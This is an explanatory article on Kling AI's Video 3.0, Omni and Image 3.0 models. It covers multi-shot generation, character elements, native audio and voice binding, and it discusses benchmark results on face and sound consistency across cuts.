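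A three-minute film needs at least twelve 15-second clips, which take 2,160 credits at 1080p with sound if every clip succeeds at the first attempt. Kling AI advises users to set credits aside for retries and to run a short test before a large project. With three attempts per clip, the film would take 6,480 credits, which is about $40 worth of an Ultra subscription or nearly ten months of credits on the Standard plan. Filming three minutes with actors and a crew would cost far more, but this comparison leaves out the hours someone spends writing prompts, choosing between takes and editing the clips.

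## Multi-shot scenes and consistent characters in Video 3.0

A film usually shows a conversation in several shots, starting with one that establishes where the two people are and then moving to closer views of whoever is speaking or listening. Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni can generate the whole exchange, including the cuts, as one clip.

Generating the shots together should also help keep characters consistent, because all the shots share one latent. If Kling 3.0 still uses full attention, the patches of a face in the fourth shot can draw on those in the first. None of this carries over to the next clip, so users need a saved element to bring a character back.

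### Two ways to plan the cuts

The model generates a single continuous shot unless the user turns on the Multi-Shot switch. The user can then let the model choose the cuts or open Custom Multi-Shot and write a plan for them.

In the automatic mode, the model can work from an ordinary description. One example in Kling AI's launch guide describes a man ordering pasta and steak in a restaurant and never mentions a camera, so the model chooses the number of shots, their timing and their angles. Another example, a conversation on a villa terrace, includes a few camera directions and leaves the rest to the model. Even in this mode, the model may produce a single shot if the scene seems better suited to one.

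In Custom Multi-Shot, the user sets each shot's length, framing (how much of the subject fills the picture), angle, action and camera movement. The launch guide includes a four-shot script by the filmmaker Dave Clark that shows a truck driver in profile, then from the front, then his hands on the wheel, then a worn photograph of a child on the passenger seat. The photograph gives the other shots their meaning, but nothing in a prompt like "a man driving a truck" would lead the model to include it.

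Kling AI advertises support for two common editing patterns, shot-reverse-shot and cross-cutting. Shot-reverse-shot alternates between two people facing each other, showing each roughly from the other's side, and mainly requires the model to keep two faces and one room consistent. Cross-cutting alternates between separate lines of action, usually in different places at the same time, such as a burglar at a safe and the owner driving home. For this, the model has to return to each setting after showing the other.

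Both modes allow up to six shots, according to Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Multi-Shot* (2026). An earlier company post advertised "up to six camera cuts", which taken literally would make seven shots. Scenario, a platform that offers Omni through its own interface, also gives a maximum of six. It requires each shot to last at least one second and the lengths to add up to the length of the clip, so a three-second clip can have at most three shots. Other services may set lower limits. Adobe's *Generate videos using Kling* (2026) lists a limit of five shots per generation in Firefly, Adobe's online tool for making images and video.

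A detailed shot plan gives the user more control, but it may not make the characters more consistent. *PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, neither of them Kling, both with separate instructions for each shot and with one overall prompt. ByteDance's Seedance kept identity slightly better with separate instructions, scoring 0.673 against 0.642 on a scale up to 1. LTX-2.3 kept identity less well with them, scoring 0.572 against 0.697, although its average over all the criteria rose. The effect seems to depend on the model, so these results don't show which mode is better for faces in Kling 3.0.

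### Building an element

An element is a saved set of reference material for one subject. The user can build it from two to four images (a main picture and one to three further views) or from a 3- to 8-second video of a single character. Kling AI's *Kling Element Library User Guide* (2026) recommends a front view as the main picture and lists characters, animals, props, costumes, scenes and special effects as possible subjects. The user gives the element a name and a short description, and can bind a voice to a character.

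In Omni, typing "@" in the prompt brings up the saved elements. A user who has saved a man as "Alan" and a dog as "Samoyed" can write that @Alan walks in holding @Samoyed, without describing either again. The names also make clear who does what, which matters when two characters look alike.

In Kling 1.6, users of the Elements function uploaded one to four images for a clip and picked out the people, objects or settings in them, according to Kling AI's *Elements* (2025). Those images had to cover everything in the scene. In the 3.0 series, each subject can have up to four images of its own and stays available for later projects. Nonmembers can save up to 30 elements, and Ultra subscribers up to 500.

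Users who have only one picture can have Kling generate the missing angles. This is convenient for an invented character, since any plausible profile will do as long as it stays the same. For a real actor or product, the generated profile is a guess that the video model will reproduce, so real photographs from several sides are safer. The creator jerrodlew, in a newsletter that also promotes AI tools, reported appearing in multiple scenes using only three or four images and advised readers to use clear ones.

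### Adding what the start frame doesn't show

Kling AI uses the term "binding" for attaching an element to a start frame in Video 3.0. The element supplies views of the subject that the frame lacks.

The prompt for one of Kling AI's demonstrations calls for the camera to move around to the front of a girl, who then raises her head and smiles. A start frame that doesn't show her face from the front can supply her hair, her clothes and the lighting, but the model has to generate much of her face without a reference. The user can provide one by binding an element with pictures of her from other angles. If Kling 3.0 handles references as Kling-Omni did, it can take her eyes and mouth from those pictures and still follow the start frame for the rest.

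Kling AI published two results side by side, one made with the element and one made from the start frame alone. The comparison illustrates what binding is for, but a single pair selected by the company can't show how often it works.

Users can bind up to three elements to a start frame, or to a start and an end frame. The library guide says the elements must appear in those frames, though elsewhere it only recommends this. The rule makes sense if binding is meant to add detail to something already visible, but it limits stories in which people arrive later. In another demonstration, a woman leaves an elevator and walks through an office until a young man hands her a document to sign. If he isn't in the start frame, the user can't bind an element to him, so the model will generate him from the words "a young man in a formal shirt", and he may look different in the next clip.

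### Choosing between Video 3.0 and Omni

Omni doesn't need a start frame, so its elements can enter at any point. Like O1, it accepts up to seven reference images or elements, or up to four alongside a video of 3 to 10 seconds. An element appears to count once however many pictures it contains, so seven elements could include up to 28 pictures.

The input video is separate from the 3-to-8-second character video used to build an element. According to GMI Cloud's *Kling V3 Omni & Create Element Integration Guide*, Omni can edit the input video or use its style or movement to guide a new clip. The character video supplies only a character's appearance and voice.

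Video 3.0 is the simpler choice when the user already has the right opening picture, such as an approved product photograph or a storyboard frame. Omni is better suited to scenes that don't exist as a picture yet, especially when several saved characters have to appear together. Kling AI recommends Video 3.0 for marketing and Omni for films and character-driven stories, though it also recommends Omni for advertising with recurring characters.

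Using more references also makes misunderstandings more likely. A user might include a photograph of a woman in a café for the woman, the café or the warm light. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Reference Workflows for Multi-Element Video* (2026) therefore advises users to state which feature each image should guide and which shot each element belongs to.

### A 15-second scene, shot by shot

In an example from Kling AI's Omni guide, a man and a woman, each saved as an element, meet on a street corner at night. The user specifies five shots, lasting 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3 seconds.

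| Shot | Fixed by the prompt | Supplied by the elements | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–3 s) | Wide shot, neon light, wet pavement; the man smokes against a red phone booth | His build, hair and clothes | The layout of the street, the design of the booth |
| 2 (3–5 s) | Close-up of his profile, half in shadow; he looks down and asks a question | His face | Which way he faces, where the light comes from |
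| 3 (5–9 s) | Close-up of the woman's lips and earrings; she flips a coin and answers | Her mouth, and the earrings if the pictures show them | How to fit the coin into so tight a picture |
| 4 (9–12 s) | Medium shot; he smiles, breathes out smoke and replies | His face and clothes | The movement of the smoke, the street behind him |
| 5 (12–15 s) | Long shot of both, with blurred headlights between them | Both figures | How far apart they stand, where the booth is |

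The elements cover only the two people. No reference image shows the street, so the model has to invent it in the first shot and match it in the fourth and fifth. If the story continued in another clip, the street would probably look different. A user could prevent this by saving the street as a scene element.

The script also leaves out which way the characters look. Editors normally follow the 180-degree rule, which keeps the camera on one side of an imaginary line between two people. If the man faces right in his close-up, the woman should face left in hers so that they seem to be looking at each other. The user can leave this to the model or add the directions to shots 2, 3 and 4.

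Dialogue also has to fit the shot lengths. The man's question has eight words and his shot lasts two seconds, so he must speak four words a second and also look down. The woman has four seconds for eleven words. At a normal conversational pace of two or three words a second, the man's line would need about three seconds, and the extra second could come from the final shot.

This scene is a fairly easy test of face consistency because no shot requires a clear, steady view of a whole face. The first shot has strong motion blur, the second leaves half of the man's face in shadow, the third shows little more than the woman's mouth, smoke covers the man in the fourth, and the fifth shows both from far away. A harder test would cut from a well-lit portrait to an equally clear profile.

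### Long takes

The 15-second limit also applies to long takes, which have no cuts. For these, users switch Multi-Shot off, and they can still time the action by writing seconds into the prompt. In one of Kling AI's examples, a woman runs across a moonlit garden. Other runners enter at the fourth second, the camera begins to move closer at the eighth, and she throws a flower into the air after the twelfth.

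A long take avoids the sudden change of angle and distance at a cut, which helps because *CAST-Bench* found that Kling 3.0's score dropped most between one shot and two. But the camera can still return to things that left the frame, and the model has to reproduce them. Another example is a prompt for a full circle around a person standing among plaster statues. By the end of the turn, the opening statues are back in view and should look the same. That should be easier in a single generation than in an extended clip, which can lose whatever has left the frame.

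Kling AI's examples don't show how reliably the model manages this.

### Lettering and logos

Letters are difficult for video models because they are small and people notice mistakes in them immediately. If Kling 3.0's autoencoder shrinks height and width eightfold, as many do, a letter 24 pixels high is only three positions tall in the latent. A small change that would still leave a leaf looking like a leaf can turn an E into an F. Motion also adds blur, and letters on a bottle or a sleeve have to change shape correctly as it turns.

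Kling AI says the model recognizes signs, captions and logos in an uploaded picture and keeps them sharp and in place. It can also produce new lettering from a prompt. The demonstrations include a camera circling a perfume bottle with gold letters and a swinging baseball bat with the word "KLING" on it. Kling AI also claims that a logo on a character's shirt stays clear throughout a 15-second clip.

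Advertisers have the most to gain from this, because a misspelled brand name makes a clip useless to them. They can improve their chances of getting a correct label by including a close, sharp picture of it in a product element, since a start frame may show the label too small to read. When the model has to generate the label, Kling AI advises keeping the text short and stating where it should appear, which suggests that longer text is more likely to contain errors. The company has published demonstrations of this function but no error rates.

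### How well faces survive a cut

*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested faces separately from clothing and settings. The researchers, from Tianjin and Peking universities, gave 14 systems scripts that specified the time, camera and content of each shot. The main set has 250 scripts for clips of 4 or 8 seconds with two to four shots, and another 50 are for 15-second clips with four to six shots.

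To compare faces, software first finds every face in each shot. A vision-language model picks out the character in question, and a face-recognition network converts each selected face into a vector. The similarity *x* of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values counted as 0. Because this is often low even for two pictures of the same person, Huang and colleagues rescale it:

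*f*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*)^2.569

A similarity of 0.3, close to a common threshold for treating two faces as the same person, becomes 0.6, and 0.6 becomes 0.9. Each face is compared with the most similar one in the other shot, so a mismatch between a profile and a frontal view doesn't lower the score if a better match exists. The final scores run from 0 to 100.

The table shows results for the shorter clips. Some clips have no score because the software couldn't find the character's face in at least two shots. The last column counts these as zero.

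| Model | Clips with a face to compare | Score in those clips | Score over all clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 93.8% | 78.3 | 73 |
| MiniMax H3 | 96.3% | 65.3 | 63 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 87.7% | 57.9 | 51 |
| Veo 3.1 | 79.0% | 57.9 | 46 |
| Kling 3.0 | 77.8% | 58.6 | 46 |
| Kling 2.6 | 17.3% | 66.0 | 11 |

Kling 3.0's score of 58.6 corresponds to a similarity of roughly 0.29, around the recognition threshold. Clips that human judges rated as fully consistent had an average similarity of 0.515, or about 84 after rescaling. Unlike Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 came fairly close to that level. The differences between Kling 3.0, Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 in comparable clips are too small to mean much.

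Kling 3.0 improved on Kling 2.6 mainly by producing usable sequences more often. Kling 2.6 scored higher for keeping faces consistent, but it rarely produced the requested cuts, and the percentages imply that its score is based on about 14 clips, compared with 63 for Kling 3.0.

Kling 3.0 scored much higher on clothing and body shape (92.0) and on backgrounds (85.8) than on faces, but a vision-language model gave these scores on a different scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the face scores. It is still plausible that faces are harder to keep consistent, since words can describe a green coat far more precisely than a face. The face scores agreed best with human ratings of individual clips, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.46 for clothing and body shape and 0.39 for backgrounds.

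For the 15-second clips, Huang and colleagues report only a combined consistency score. Kling 3.0 scored 85.1, behind Seedance 2.0 at 90.6 and MiniMax H3 at 88.3. The same calculation gives Kling about 73 for the shorter clips, so its score wasn't lower for longer scenes. Perhaps this is because a face is more likely to appear clearly in at least two of five shots than in both shots of a two-shot clip, though the scripts also differed.

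The model followed the shot plan well. It produced the requested number of shots in 95% of the shorter clips and scored 82.4 for timing, higher than any other general-purpose model. That score is exp(−*E*/*T*), where *T* is the length of the clip and *E* is the total timing error, both in seconds, so 82.4 means an error of about 1.5 seconds in an 8-second clip. A cut that comes 0.3 seconds late adds 0.6 seconds to *E*, because it moves both the end of one shot and the start of the next. Errors of this size could matter in a two-second shot with a line of dialogue.

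Kling 3.0 failed most clearly at gradual transitions, such as dissolves, in which one shot fades into the next. It replaced more than 90% of them with hard cuts and used the requested type only 3.6% of the time, down from 17.5% for Kling 2.6. Users who want a dissolve are better off generating the shots separately and adding the dissolve in an editing program.

Kling 3.0 also handled transitions less well in scenes with more shots. *Beyond Coherence* (2026), a benchmark of professional editing techniques, scored its transitions at 0.454 with two shots, 0.387 with three or four, and 0.385 with five or six. Veo 3.1's score fell much further, from 0.424 to 0.211. Most of Kling's loss came with the third or fourth shot, so a user who already needs four shots has little reason to avoid a fifth for the sake of transitions.

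MSBench used only text, so it tested Kling 3.0 without elements, the feature Kuaishou designed to keep faces the same. The results show how much the model needs such help, but not how much elements provide. ByteDance's engineers tested Omni with references in *Seedance 2.0* (2026), their report on a competing model, and found that their own model was clearly better at preserving a subject's appearance. In the broader comparison of videos made from references, Kling 3.0 Omni ranked second and the older O1 third on some criteria, and the order was reversed on others. ByteDance had an obvious interest in its own model's lead but little to gain from ranking one Kling model above another, so the mixed ranking of Omni and O1 is more damaging to Kling AI's claim that Omni was a major improvement on O1.

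## Speech and sound in Video 3.0

Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni can both generate speech, sound effects, background noise and music along with the picture, a feature Kling AI calls native audio. Characters' lips have to match their words, and a character who returns after a cut needs the same voice as well as the same face.

### Generating sound and picture together

Earlier systems mostly used one model to make a silent video and another to add a soundtrack based on the finished frames. This can work well for a slamming door, because the frames show when the door closes. Speech is harder to add afterwards because the mouth movements are already fixed. In joint generation, sound and picture both start as random noise and influence each other at every diffusion step, so a shrug or a breath can be generated along with the words.

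Kuaishou has not described its method in detail, but *SkyReels-V4* (2026), from the SkyReels team at Skywork AI, describes a comparable design. Like Kling 3.0, the SkyReels model makes clips of up to 15 seconds at 1080p with several shots and sound. It shows one way such a model can work, though Kling's network may work differently.

The Skywork model has two branches with the same structure, one for video and one for sound. Within each layer, the branches exchange information through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one branch and the keys and values from the other. If *a* stands for the sound features and *v* for the video features, each layer computes

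*a*′ = *a* + CrossAttention(queries from *a*, keys and values from *v*)

*v*′ = *v* + CrossAttention(queries from *v*, keys and values from *a*′)

If a character is about to say "bread", the half-formed sound of the *b* and the patches around the mouth influence each other. Over many steps, this can bring the sound and the picture to match on when the lips close.

The network has to match sounds to the frames from the same moment. Five seconds of video become 21 steps in the latent, while the same length of sound becomes 218 tokens. The network marks time with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each token's query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Sound token 109 is halfway through the clip, but position 109 is far beyond the last video step. The developers therefore multiply the sound positions by 21/218, or about 0.096, which moves token 109 to position 10.5, the middle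 of the video.

A sound token covers about 23 milliseconds, and a video step covers about 240 milliseconds. A lip closure lasting 100 milliseconds spans roughly four sound tokens but less than half of one video step, which makes it harder to time in the picture than in the sound.

Skywork's developers started the video branch from an existing video model and trained the sound branch on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, mostly speech. Before training the two branches together, they used SyncNet, a network that compares mouth movements with speech, to discard clips in which the two were more than three frames apart or matched poorly. Without this filter, the model would learn mismatched lip movements from badly dubbed films.

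Kuaishou's own researchers have tried a different design in Apollo, a model with 26 billion parameters described in *Unified Multi-Task Audio-Video Joint Generation* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026). Apollo has no separate branches and processes video, sound and the descriptions of each in the same attention operation. Apollo's design would fit Kling AI's description of 3.0 as handling text, images and audio in "a single stream" better than Skywork's does, but Kuaishou has not said whether Apollo and Kling 3.0 are related.

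Sound adds few tokens in either design. Apollo uses 43 audio tokens per second, or 215 for a five-second clip, while the picture typically needs tens of thousands. If Kling works in a similar way, attention alone is unlikely to explain why its clips with sound cost 50% more.

### Languages, dialects and accents

Kling 3.0 can produce dialogue in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Users write each line in the language they want to hear, and the rest of the prompt can be in a different language. In one of Kling AI's examples, the stage directions are in English and a comedian tells his jokes in Chinese. Characters in the same scene can speak different languages, and a single character can switch between them.

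The model translates lines in any other language into English, so a German line comes out as English speech and may be longer or shorter than the user planned. Anyone making a film in German, French or Portuguese still has to dub it. The lack of Portuguese is surprising, since Brazil is a core market for Kuaishou's video app.

The user can also name a dialect or accent next to a line. Kling AI lists Northeastern, Beijing, Taiwanese, Cantonese and Sichuanese speech for Chinese, and American, British and Indian accents for English. Both lists end with "etc.", so the full range is unclear. "Taiwanese" could mean Taiwan-accented Mandarin or Taiwanese Hokkien, which is a separate language. Kling AI lists no regional accents for Spanish, Japanese or Korean.

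An accent changes how a character pronounces words, but a dialect can also change the words themselves. In the company's Cantonese demonstration, a tired office worker criticizes a colleague's proposal using Cantonese vocabulary and grammar, mixed with English words such as "logic" and "core value", as is common in Hong Kong offices. The script supplies most of the dialect, and the model has to pronounce it. Kling AI doesn't explain whether the model, if given a line in standard Chinese and asked for Cantonese, would rephrase it or read the formal wording with Cantonese pronunciation.

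Instructions about voices can also be vague, so a user who wants a particular voice has to describe it precisely. The prompt for the company's perfume advertisement includes the phrase "lazy French female voice, British accent". This could mean a Frenchwoman who learned her English in Britain, or a British voice with a manner the writer considers French.

### Who says which line

Kling AI says Video 3.0 handles scenes with three or more speakers better than Video 2.6 did, provided the prompt makes clear who says what. These scenes are harder than those with one person because the model has to match each line to a face, choose a fitting voice for each speaker and keep the other mouths still.

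In the company's example of a family at home, the prompt introduces each line with "Mom", "Dad", "Boy" or "Girl" and a tone, such as "in an excited tone". These labels work because each fits only one person in the picture. If there were two boys, the user would need to write something like "the boy in the green sweater". In Omni, named elements avoid this problem.

Users can also schedule sounds shot by shot, but the prompt has to be consistent. In a ten-second example by the filmmaker Nigel Watson, a man called Goro lectures a young woman in a locker room while his cigarette crackles. He speaks in close-up between seconds two and four, before a cut to her listening. But the prompt puts his whole 28-word speech under the last shot, which lasts two seconds. Nobody can speak 14 words a second, so the model has to infer that the speech runs through the whole clip.

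Even then, the timing of the puff of smoke doesn't fit. The prompt asks for it on the word "pop" between the sixth and eighth seconds, but "pop" is the fourth word of the speech. If Goro starts talking at the beginning and keeps a steady pace, he says it within the first two seconds. Splitting the speech and placing each part under its own shot would remove both problems.

### Binding a voice to a character

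By default, the model chooses a voice that suits the character and the prompt, and may change it in the next clip. Users can prevent this by binding a voice to an element. If the element comes from a video of the character, Kling extracts the voice along with the appearance, and the user can keep or replace that voice. The mobile app also lets people record themselves for this purpose. For an element made from pictures, the user can supply a recording of someone who has consented, extract a voice from a video or select one of Kling's own.

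Kling AI's launch guide to Omni gives two minimum lengths for the recording, 3 seconds in the main text and 5 seconds in the FAQ, which also sets a maximum of 30 seconds. The recording should contain one person speaking at a moderate pace in a neutral tone, with little background noise. Once the voice is bound, Kling AI advises against describing it in the prompt, presumably because the description could conflict with the recording.

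Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Sonate*, show one way to build such a feature. They also work at Kuaishou, but the company has not said whether Kling 3.0 uses their method. Their system converts each line into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and represents each phoneme as a vector *p*. A separate network turns the voice sample into a vector *s* that describes the speaker and not the words. The system then computes

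*p*′ = *p* + *s* + *d*

for every phoneme in the line, where *d* is a vector that identifies which of two speakers is talking. Every sound thus carries information about its content, its voice and its speaker. The researchers found that *d* made two-person dialogue more stable even without voice samples.

When there is no voice sample, *s* is zero and the model chooses a voice itself. This complicates guidance, which strengthens the user's input by moving the result away from a prediction made without it. If that prediction uses *s* = 0, guidance only moves the result away from a voice the model chose freely, which could be a good one. Qiang and colleagues instead feed recorded noise into the voice network and move the result away from the prediction this produces, which made the speech more stable and the voice closer to the sample.

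Voice binding did not help with editing existing footage, because edited clips were still silent at launch. Kling AI marked sound with video input as "Not Supported Yet". A user who only removed a passer-by from a filmed conversation might still be able to add the original soundtrack back in an ordinary editing program, but changing what someone said required a separate dubbing tool. By comparison, *SkyReels-V4* generates new sound for edited clips, which keeps sound and picture together but does not preserve the original recording.

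### A bilingual scene

A prompt for a six-second clip might read: "A grandmother, her daughter and the daughter's American husband sit at a kitchen table. The grandmother puts soup in front of him and says, 'Come.' He says, 'It's very hot.' She says in Spanish, 'Espera un minuto.'" A human reader would probably understand the scene, but four details leave room for error.

| Wording | Possible readings | Clearer version |
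|---|---|---|
| "Come" | Spanish for "eat", with two syllables, or the English word | Grandmother (in Spanish, warmly): "Come, hijo." |
| "She says" | The grandmother or the daughter | Daughter (in Spanish, calmly): "Espera un minuto." |
| "American husband" | His nationality only, or also his accent | Husband (in English, American accent): "It's very hot." |
| "in Spanish" | The last line only, or both women's lines | A language label on every line |

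The first problem is the most serious because the English and Spanish words spelled "come" differ in sound, meaning and lip movement. Adding "hijo" ("son") helps as much as the label because that word exists only in Spanish.

Even with the clearer version, the grandmother could sound Mexican or Castilian, and Kling AI lists neither accent. If the user has bound a voice from an English recording to the daughter, she might speak Spanish with an English accent or like a native speaker, and the launch guides don't cover this. The user may have to find out by trying. Each attempt at 1080p uses 72 credits, or 84 with voice control in Video 3.0.

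The six-second length is also deliberate. The three lines total eight words, which take three or four seconds to say at a conversational pace, and the remaining time covers the soup and the pauses between speakers. A fifteen-second clip would leave a long gap, and researchers have found that video models sometimes fill such gaps with unrequested speech.

### What happens to sound across cuts

That observation comes from *CAST-Bench*, a test of sound in AI video by researchers from four Chinese universities. It has 900 prompts, 100 for each of nine kinds of sound, including speech, animals, instruments and background noise. Of these, 439 call for a single shot and 461 for two to nine shots. Each prompt has a specification that lists every sound, its source and its place in the clip.

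The researchers scored 12 models on 18 measures covering picture quality, consistency and sound. For a scene on a basketball court, for example, an audio model has to answer nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it can hear sneakers screeching or a distant siren. For dialogue, speech-recognition software transcribes the clip and compares the result with the script. The score is

max(0, 1 − *errors* / *words in the script*)

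where errors are wrong, missing or added words. A ten-word line with one wrong word and one missing word scores 0.8.

The overall score runs from 0 to 100. Five measures count for 10% each: face consistency, audio quality, the presence of the requested sounds, the match between speakers and lines, and the accuracy of the words. The other measures make up the remaining half in equal parts.

To check the automatic scores, three people rated 50 videos from each model. Their ratings put the videos in a similar order to the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.833 for single-shot videos and 0.784 for videos with several shots. Agreement was higher for matching speakers to lines (0.872) and lower for plausible movement (0.602).

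The researchers published results by number of shots for Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's Wan 2.7:

| Model | One shot | Nine shots | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 78.03 | 69.97 | 8.06 |
| Wan 2.7 | 70.43 | 56.79 | 13.64 |
| Kling 3.0 | 68.74 | 53.37 | 15.37 |

Kling 3.0 had the lowest starting score and the largest drop, but its nine-shot score is a poor guide to normal use. Kling's multi-shot mode allows only six shots, and the clips were about ten seconds long, so nine shots would last just over a second each. A clip with six shots instead of nine gets two thirds of the points for shot count, which lowers the overall score by only 1.3 points, but it can also lose the dialogue and sounds that belonged to the missing shots. The benchmark has only eight nine-shot prompts, each run three times.

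Kling 3.0's average for all multi-shot prompts, 57.9, is more informative. Only 43 of the 461 prompts exceed six shots, so the six-shot limit can't explain most of the gap between this score and the single-shot score of 68.7. Kling 3.0 ranked tenth of 12 models on single-shot prompts and seventh of nine on multi-shot prompts. Omni scored slightly higher, with 69.8 on single-shot prompts and 60.2 on multi-shot prompts.

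The table shows four of the sound measures. In each cell, the first number is for single shots and the second is for several shots. We converted the lip offset from frames to milliseconds. A lower offset is better.

| Measure | Kling 3.0 | Kling 3.0 Omni | Seedance 2.0 | Wan 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the words (0–1) | 0.76 / 0.47 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.34 |
| Right speaker and line (2–10) | 6.7 / 5.1 | 7.1 / 5.5 | 8.1 / 5.9 | 7.5 / 5.0 |
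| Requested sounds present (0–1) | 0.63 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.43 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.54 |
| Lip offset | 113 / 282 ms | 74 / 242 ms | 55 / 194 ms | 144 / 337 ms |

The first three measures account for 6.7 points of the 10.8-point difference between Kling 3.0's two averages, so most of the loss was in sound. Cuts affected the words about as much in Seedance 2.0 as in Kling 3.0, and more in Wan 2.7. Kling's particular weakness was leaving out requested sounds. A user who needs a specific effect in a particular shot may do better to add it in an editing program.

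Most viewers can notice an offset of more than a quarter of a second. The measurement method may account for part of it, though, because SyncNet can give misleading results when the picture cuts to someone who is listening.

Adding speakers lowered Kling 3.0's sound scores much less than adding cuts did. In the speech prompts, its average for sound in a single shot was 66.1 with one speaker and 65.4 with more than one. With several shots, the averages were 54.0 and 52.5. The benchmark groups two speakers together with three or more, so its results can't confirm Kling AI's claim about larger groups. Models in general rarely produced two people talking at once. Usually the speakers took turns, a line was missing, or both people said the same words.

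The researchers gave the Kling models Chinese prompts because the English ones exceeded the models' length limit, while all the other models received English prompts. This may have affected the comparison, but it is unclear whether it helped or hurt Kling.

### Lips, words and voices in other tests

*MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested clips made from reference pictures. Four of the 12 authors belong to the Kling team, so the study isn't independent, although some of its results are unfavorable to Kling. In the main test, Kling 3.0 came fifth of six models for lip synchronization, scoring 2.86 against 4.53 for Google's Gemini Omni. The researchers warn that their measure favors steady faces seen from the front. After they removed unsuitable clips, 47 of Kling's and 84 of Gemini Omni's remained.

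Kling 3.0 did much better on the words, delivering 90.6% of English speech items and 97.6% of Chinese ones correctly. Its combined score for speech content was the highest of the six. Most of its errors were minor, such as an extra word or a repeated phrase in English. These percentages can't be compared directly with the much worse results in *CAST-Bench*, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each item was correct, and only about 30% of their prompts called for several shots. The CAST-Bench prompts contained many more cuts.

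Zhang and colleagues also ran 50 prompts with voice samples or reference videos. For similarity to the supplied voice, Kling 3.0 scored 1.724 and Seedance 2.0 scored 2.690, where higher is better. Neither model reproduced the voices reliably. The gap between them is less certain, because the same table lists exactly 2.690 for Seedance's lip synchronization, and one of the two figures could be a copying error. Still, the result casts doubt on Kling AI's promise that a character will "sound the same" in every clip.

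In *AVBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the older Video 2.6 showed the opposite pattern to Kling 3.0, with the best lip synchronization and the lowest word accuracy of the five models compared. The tests used different prompts and competitors, so this doesn't prove that lip movement got worse in version 3.0. Video 2.6 also rarely produced the cuts users asked for, and an uninterrupted view of a face makes synchronization easier to achieve and measure.

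ByteDance, a competitor, has published its own audio scores for Kling 3.0, but there appears to be no independent test of the model's accents or dialects. There is also little evidence about three of its five languages. The 100 speech prompts in CAST-Bench include four in Japanese, two in Spanish and one in Korean, far too few to judge the model in any of them. Automatic transcription would be a poor test of accents, because a Sichuanese line delivered in standard Mandarin could produce the same transcript and lose no points.

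## Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni

Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni both generate still pictures from text and edit existing ones. Users can keep the pictures as posters or product photographs, or use them as start frames for videos. Omni adds 4K output and Image Series Mode, which produces several related pictures in one generation.

The limits depend partly on where people use the models. Kling AI offers the models on its website and through an API, which lets other companies' software use them. *Kling*, Alibaba Cloud's reference page for customers, lists a limit of one input picture for Image 3.0, while Kling AI's guide lists ten.

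| | Image 3.0 | Image 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Reference images | Up to 10 (1 through Alibaba Cloud) | Up to 10, including saved elements |
| Highest resolution | 2K | 4K |
| Pictures per request | 1 to 9 separate ones | 1 to 9 separate ones, or a series of 2 to 9 |
| API price per picture | $0.028 | $0.028 at 1K or 2K, $0.056 at 4K |

The prices come from Kling AI's fact sheet and date from May 2026. API customers have little reason to choose Image 3.0, since Omni does more for the same price. But some platforms may not offer both. The help page of Artlist, which sells stock footage and AI tools, describes Image 3.0 with 1K and 2K output and doesn't mention Omni.

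### References, styles and edits

Users refer to uploaded pictures by number. In one of Kling AI's examples, the boy from Image 1 imitates a fox pose from Image 3, and the girl from Image 2 imitates a rabbit pose from the same picture. The model has to use only the poses from Image 3. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 and IMAGE 3.0 Omni* (2026) advises users to state what each picture is for, as with video references.

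For style transfer, the user can write "Change the style of Image 1 to that of Image 2" or name a style, such as watercolor, pixel art or embroidery. Kling AI also suggests Pixar, Marvel, the Simpsons and Studio Ghibli, and lists watermark removal among other possible edits. Publishing such pictures commercially carries a copyright risk.

Local editing changes only one part of a picture. The user can describe the change in words, select an area, draw an arrow to an object or sketch the result. The recommended wording begins with "Keep everything else unchanged", because the model must infer what to preserve if no area is selected. Vague directions often fail, so Kling AI warns against "Switch the boy's head and feet direction" and recommends asking the model to rotate the boy so that his head faces downward.

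Kling AI's *Kling Image 3.0 Advanced* (2026) describes editing with a mask, in which the user paints over an area and the model regenerates only that part. Kuaishou does not appear to have explained its method. A common one uses the same mixture of picture and noise as training. Let *m* be 1 inside the painted area and 0 outside it. At each diffusion step, the system replaces the latent *z*ₜ with

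*m*·*z*ₜ + (1 − *m*)·[(1 − *t*)·*z*(original) + *t*·*ε*]

The model denoises the area inside the mask as usual. At each step, the system replaces the area outside the mask with the original latent, noised to match that step. When *t* reaches 0, no noise remains and the latent outside the mask equals the original. The network receives both areas as input at every step, so it can match the new object to the existing light and perspective.

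The article also mentions a "redraw intensity" from 0 to 1. In the common method, this sets the starting value of *t*. At 0.3, the painted area begins as 70 percent original and 30 percent noise, so its main shapes survive. At 1, it begins as pure noise and the model can put anything there.

Some of the controls the article describes may not exist. It mentions adjustable weights for each reference and a guidance strength setting, but Kling AI's API reference, *Omni Image Generation*, lists neither. The website could offer more settings than the API, but the article also confuses the image model with Video 3.0 Omni in several places, so it is weak evidence on such details.

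### What "direct" 4K means

The simplest way to get a large picture is to enlarge a small one. Alibaba Cloud gives 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as an example of a square picture at 1K. If 2K and 4K each double the sides, the sizes are:

| Setting | Square picture | Pixels | Width in print at 300 pixels per inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.0 million | 9 cm |
| 2K | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4.2 million | 17 cm |
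| 4K | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 35 cm |

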